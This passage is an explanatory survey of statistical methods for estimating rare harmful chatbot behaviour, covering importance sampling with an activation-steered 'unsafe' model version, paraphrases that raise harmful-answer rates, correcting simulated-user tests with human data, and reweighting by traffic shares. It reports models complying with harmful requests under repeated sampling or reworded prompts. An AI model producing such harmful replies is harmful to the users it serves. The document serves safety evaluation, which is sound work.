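Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to the same query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling of the replies.

They first showed how much harmful compliance a test can miss if it checks only one reply to each request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

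A language model judged the replies, so some of the increase could come from false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would appear to have succeeded at least once even if none had. Olmo's lower figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, unless the judge makes more mistakes with some models than with others.

To estimate the probabilities efficiently, the researchers build an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference back while it writes, which makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and weight them:

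$$\text{elicitation probability} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}$$

Here *k* is the number of replies, and *h* is 1 if the judge labels reply *x* as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to write them. The estimate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000.

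The weights become erratic if the two versions differ too much, because a few replies can then dominate the sum. The researchers therefore keep the versions close, for example by letting the unsafe version write only the beginning of a reply and the original finish it. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For the rarest behaviours, the plain samples contain too few failures to check the estimates reliably.

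The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude. The experiments cover only single messages, and only models that do not reason before answering.

Rewording a request often changed its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer 0.02% of the time to one question about spreading xenophobia, but 45% of the time to its worst paraphrase. If people used all 26 wordings equally often, the model would give a harmful answer at least 1.7% of the time. If only one person in 10,000 used the worst wording and everyone else used the original, the rate would be about 0.025%. Measuring each wording's probability more precisely would not narrow this range.

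### How common are the inputs that fail?

If each kind of request in the rate formula is a single message, its conditional failure rate is its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues estimate this probability for chosen messages, and Jones and colleagues forecast its highest values for a given mix of messages. Neither method estimates what share of real traffic each message makes up. Angell and colleagues say that a user model of ordinary prompts would be an extremely valuable next step, and they would need simulated users to extend their method to whole conversations.

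Other methods avoid the problem by inventing a distribution. Wu and Hilton, who formalised the estimation of low probabilities for language models, calculated how often artificial inputs would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, turn random numbers into strings of words and send these to a chatbot. They keep the strings that produce the worst replies, generate similar ones, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth in each round, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000.

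Their method works on closed models and needs as few as 200 queries, but so far they have applied it only to excessively long or repetitive replies. They say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common a behaviour is in deployment.

For rare groups, the share of traffic is usually the most uncertain number in the calculation. Suppose all failures occur in a group that makes up one conversation in 100,000, and the chatbot fails 10% of the time there. The true overall failure rate is then one per million conversations. A company that labels a million random conversations will find about ten from this group, so its estimate of the group's share will typically be off by about a third. If it then runs 1,000 tests on the group, its estimate of the failure rate there will typically be off by about 9%. The combined error in the overall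 rate is 33%, and running 100,000 tests instead would reduce it only to 32%.

Labelling 100 million conversations and keeping the 1,000 tests would reduce the error to 10%. A company may be able to afford this, since a small classifier can label a conversation without anyone having to generate and grade a new reply. Outsiders have to rely on published shares, which can be heavily rounded. OpenAI's figure of 0.01% for messages with signs of psychosis or mania could stand for anything from about 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range. Any error in that share produces a proportional error in the estimated rate of a harm that occurs only in that group.

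Classifier mistakes add uncertainty, and their effect depends on where the test inputs come from. Suppose the rare group makes up one in 100,000 conversations, and the classifier also wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 100,000. The group then appears twice as large as it is. If the evaluator draws test inputs at random from the flagged conversations, half of them are ordinary, so the measured failure rate halves and the final estimate stays correct. If simulated users supply the inputs, all of them belong to the rare group, so the measured failure rate doesn't fall and the estimated harm rate is twice the true one.

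## Can a small sample of real users correct a simulation?

Simulated conversations are cheap enough to run by the thousand. Conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, but a few hundred may be enough to measure how far off the simulated failure rate is and adjust for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that for simple averages it matches the difference estimator, an older formula from survey statistics.

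### The correction and its standard error

The evaluator runs simulated users on a large number of scenarios, *N*, and records their failure rate, *s<sub>N</sub>*. On another *n* scenarios, a real person and a simulated user each talk to the same chatbot, and the same grader labels both conversations. If people fail at a rate of *h<sub>n</sub>* in these pairs and simulated users at a rate of *s<sub>n</sub>*, then

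$$\text{corrected rate} = s_N + (h_n - s_n)$$

Suppose simulated users fail 20% of the time on 10,000 scenarios. On 200 scenarios given to both real and simulated users, real users fail 31% of the time and simulated users 19%. The simulation is 12 points too low there, so adding 12 points to the original 20% gives a corrected rate of 32%.

The standard error depends on *D*, the share of pairs in which one conversation fails and the other doesn't:

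$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s_N(1-s_N)}{N} + \frac{D-(h_n-s_n)^2}{n}}$$

With 10,000 simulated scenarios, the first term is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs. The table shows two sets of pairs with the same failure rates but different amounts of disagreement.

| Result in 200 pairs | 16% disagree | 26% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 34 | 24 |
| Only the real person's conversation fails | 28 | 38 |
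| Only the simulated user's conversation fails | 4 | 14 |
| Neither fails | 134 | 124 |
| Corrected rate | 32% | 32% |
| Standard error of corrected rate | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error from the people alone | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

With 16% disagreement, the simulation improves the estimate about as much as recruiting another 90 people would. With 26%, the evaluator should ignore the simulation and report the 31% from the people. The two methods perform equally well when about 45 of the 200 pairs disagree.

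A simulator's usefulness therefore depends on whether its simulated users fail on the same scenarios as people. If a simulator had exactly the right overall rate, 31%, but its failures were unrelated to people's, the standard error would be 4.6 points, worse than in either column. A simulator that is always 12 points too low can be very useful if it fails on the same scenarios as people, because the correction removes a constant error.

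The customer-service conversations from Kantharuban and Mueller suggest how closely simulated and real outcomes might agree. The study's best score for matching individual outcomes was 0.62. If the simulated customers failed about as often as the people, that score corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.24, and even the best use of the simulation would reduce the number of human conversations needed by only about 6%. Three of the methods they compared also built each simulated customer from the corresponding person's finished conversation, which an evaluator would not have for the 10,000 scenarios that no person attempts.

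### Giving the simulation less weight

An evaluator can use part of a mediocre simulation's information by multiplying its contribution by a weight, *λ*, between 0 and 1:

$$\text{corrected rate} = h_n + \lambda\,(s_N - s_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the data from real users. For the pairs with 26% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.4, which lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 3.1 points, slightly below the error from using real users alone.

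But the best weight has to come from the same small sample, and a bad choice can make the estimate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats human data alone only when the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.07 for 200. Failures are yes-or-no data, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

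The usual formula for the uncertainty also treats the estimated weight as known exactly. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples, Mani and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. They recommend splitting the labelled examples in half, choosing the weight on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

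### Which people are in the sample

The correction estimates the failure rate for people like those in the paired sample, on scenarios like those in the simulation. If the participants are paid volunteers acting out a medical problem, the result applies to paid volunteers. If the scenarios contain too few high-risk requests, the corrected rate still underweights them, because the method corrects errors in simulated behaviour within the scenarios but doesn't change the mix of scenarios.

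Missing conversations can also bias the result, for example if people whose conversations went badly are less likely to let researchers read them. Song and colleagues show this type of problem with house prices. When the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself, all the methods they tried gave biased estimates, including a plain analysis of the observed prices.

They also warn against training and correcting a simulator with the same data. If a developer uses the same 200 real conversations for both, the simulator's output will match them unusually closely because it was trained on them. The correction will then be too small and the confidence interval too narrow.

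### Results with simulated survey respondents

Surveys are well suited to testing the correction because researchers can compare the corrected result with the answers of everyone who took part. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had language models answer three questions as members of the American public. The questions were about how much they had eaten the previous day, their standard of living and the Supreme Court. The four ways of simulating respondents were off by 35% to 86%, averaged over the three questions.

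Correcting the simulated estimates with 100 human answers and a tuned weight reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers. The average weight on the simulation was 0.3 for the standard of living, 0.15 for food and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the Supreme Court estimate was almost entirely the human average. Using the simulation was equivalent to adding at most 14 people for every 100 surveyed, and usually fewer than seven. Giving it full weight made the estimates considerably less precise than the human answers alone.

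A single correction for the whole population can make the estimate worse for some groups. In the food survey, it reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Similarly, a correction based mostly on healthy adults could improve the estimate of a chatbot's overall failure rate while making the estimate for teenagers worse.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports similar results for 201 questions from two larger surveys. With the same number of people answering each question, the tuned correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6% in one survey and 1.5% in the other. The best weight on the simulation was zero for 66 of the questions, including some from the survey where the model's answers agreed fairly well with people's on average.

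Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more by moving people to the questions on which the simulation was least informative. If all questions are equally important and cost the same, the best number of people for each is proportional to the square root of the variance left after the correction. An evaluator doesn't know that variance before the survey, so they trained a model on earlier questions to predict it from a question's wording. Together with the correction, this reduced the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, which is like needing about a tenth fewer human answers for the same accuracy. A chatbot developer could similarly assign most of its human testers to the kinds of scenario where earlier simulations had differed from human results.

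### Why the correction fails for rare harms

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation out of 2,000. With 200 paired conversations, there is a 90% chance that no person sees a failure. If no simulated user in those pairs sees one either, the correction is zero and the corrected rate equals the simulated rate, even if that rate is wrong. The estimated uncertainty would also be almost zero, because none of the pairs disagree. If one person sees a failure and no simulated user does, the correction adds 0.5 percentage points, which is ten times the true rate.

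Estimating this rate to within about 10% using only real users would take around 200,000 conversations. If simulated users failed as often as real ones, and 90% of the human failures had a matching simulated failure, 40,000 human conversations would be enough, which is still far more than any of the human studies of simulated users has collected. If only half of the failures matched, giving the simulated results full weight would not reduce the number of human conversations needed.

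Even a perfect simulator may not reach that level of agreement, because a chatbot's replies are partly random. If a message gets a harmful reply 10% of the time, a person who receives one and sends the same message again will usually get a harmless reply. The evaluator can run each simulated conversation many times and use the average as a prediction. But if every risky conversation gets a harmful reply 10% of the time, knowing exactly which conversations are risky reduces the number of human conversations needed by only about 10%.

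Choosing which cases people should check, instead of drawing them at random, can introduce another error. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on 142,404 card payments, of which about 0.15% were fraudulent. People checked 2.5% of the payments, enough for a random sample to contain five or six frauds. Three methods concentrated on payments that were hard for a model to classify, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% when payments were chosen at random.

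The researchers suspect the model's confident mistakes caused the problem. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the selective methods seldom checked them. A sample that missed these frauds produced an estimate that was too low and looked too certain. Importance sampling of chatbot conversations would have the same weakness if some harms begin with messages that look harmless.

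### Reweighting to known shares

The mix of users needs a separate correction, called post-stratification, which weights each group by its known share of traffic. This reweighting turned the invented chatbot's test score of 3.5% into a rate of 34 per 100,000.

*ConsumerSim*, the system in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), applies census-based weights to survey respondents played by GPT-4o. It also combines each group's simulated answers with a prior expectation, which mainly affects groups with few answers. In a chatbot evaluation, if 3 of a group's 20 simulated conversations fail and the evaluator counts a prior expectation of 5% as another 20 conversations, the estimated failure rate is (3 + 1) ÷ 40, or 10%, instead of 15%. This makes small groups' estimates less erratic but can hide a rate that really is high, which is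 a serious drawback when the group consists of vulnerable users.

Population shares are easiest to find for age, sex and country, but these may be poor groups to use for reweighting. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark in which language models treated identity as a stronger predictor of attitudes than it is among real people. Reweighting such a simulation would change the result too much. Suppose a chatbot really fails 1.2% of younger users and 1.0% of older ones, but the simulated rates are 2.0% and 0.2%. If half of the users are young, both sets of rates average 1.1%. If 70% are young, the true rate is 1.14%, but the reweighted simulation gives 1.46%.

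Matching each trait separately also leaves combinations of traits unchecked. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that a simulated population can match people's answers to every survey question and still contain respondents unlike any in the human sample. On one overall measure of correlation, a generator that drew every answer independently scored about the same as a second group of real people. For a chatbot, the most useful groups are therefore those defined by combinations that affect its failure rate, such as teenagers asking about extreme dieting, if we know how common those groups are.

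### Ranges over simulators and unknown shares

When no human data exist, an evaluator can run the same test with several simulators and report the lowest and highest rates. A wide range shows that the result depends on which simulator is used, but a narrow range is only weak evidence of accuracy because simulators tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator who picked three or four of the general-purpose simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested at Carnegie Mellon could easily have reported a range entirely below the human failure rate. Mixing simulators that behave differently has the same limitation.

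A sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions instead. Suppose the evaluator of the invented chatbot knows its failure rates but can only estimate that sensitive requests make up 1% to 5% of traffic and high-risk requests 0.05% to 0.3%.

| Sensitive share | High-risk share | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| 2.9% | 0.1% | 34 |
| 5% | 0.05% | 39 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 45 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 64 |

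The range of 20 to 64 has no probability attached, and its accuracy depends on the limits the evaluator chose, so it isn't a confidence interval. It is still more informative than a single figure of 34. By the same calculation, doubling the sensitive share from 2.9% would raise the rate to 48, while doubling the high-risk share from 0.1% would raise it to 44, so the sensitive share is the one to measure first.

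Evaluators can also work backwards from a decision. If the developer would delay a release at 50 failures per 100,000, and the sensitive share is 2.9%, the high-risk share would have to be at least 0.26% to cause a delay. Experts may find it easier to judge whether the share could plausibly be that high than to estimate it.

### What a published rate should state

A reader can check a harm rate only if the publisher provides the information used to produce it. Most of this information is counts, shares and instructions, which companies can publish without releasing any user's messages.

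| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The definition of the misbehaviour, the unit, and the numbers of failures and conversations | Calculate the chance error and avoid comparing unlike rates |
| The model version, product instructions, tools and filters | Judge whether the tested chatbot matches the public one |
| Each group's failure rate and share of traffic, with the source and dates of the shares | Recalculate the rate for newer or different traffic |
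| Excluded traffic and its estimated size | Test how much the missing users could change the rate |
| The simulator's model and instructions, including any order to provoke failures, and the rule for ending conversations | Repeat the test and recognise a stress test |
| The grader's model and instructions, and its mistakes on replies that people have labelled | Correct for false alarms and missed failures |
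| How the human participants were recruited, and how many pairs fell into each of the four possible results | Recalculate the corrected rate and its standard error |
| Results with other simulators and other plausible shares | See how much the rate depends on the assumptions |

The four counts in the paired comparison are especially valuable because failure rates of 31% for people and 19% for simulated users fit both columns of the first table. Only the counts show whether the simulation is useful. For forecasts, the publisher should also register the numbers before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4.

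*SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing chatbots that judge how urgently patients need care, discloses several of these details. The same version of Claude played the patients and graded the conversations, and in India the chatbot under test was also a Claude model. Physiotherapists there had set the correct answers in advance, which limits how much the grader could bias the scores towards Claude. The paper also reports that a single clinician set the correct answers in Kenya and South Africa, so nobody measured how often another clinician would have disagreed.
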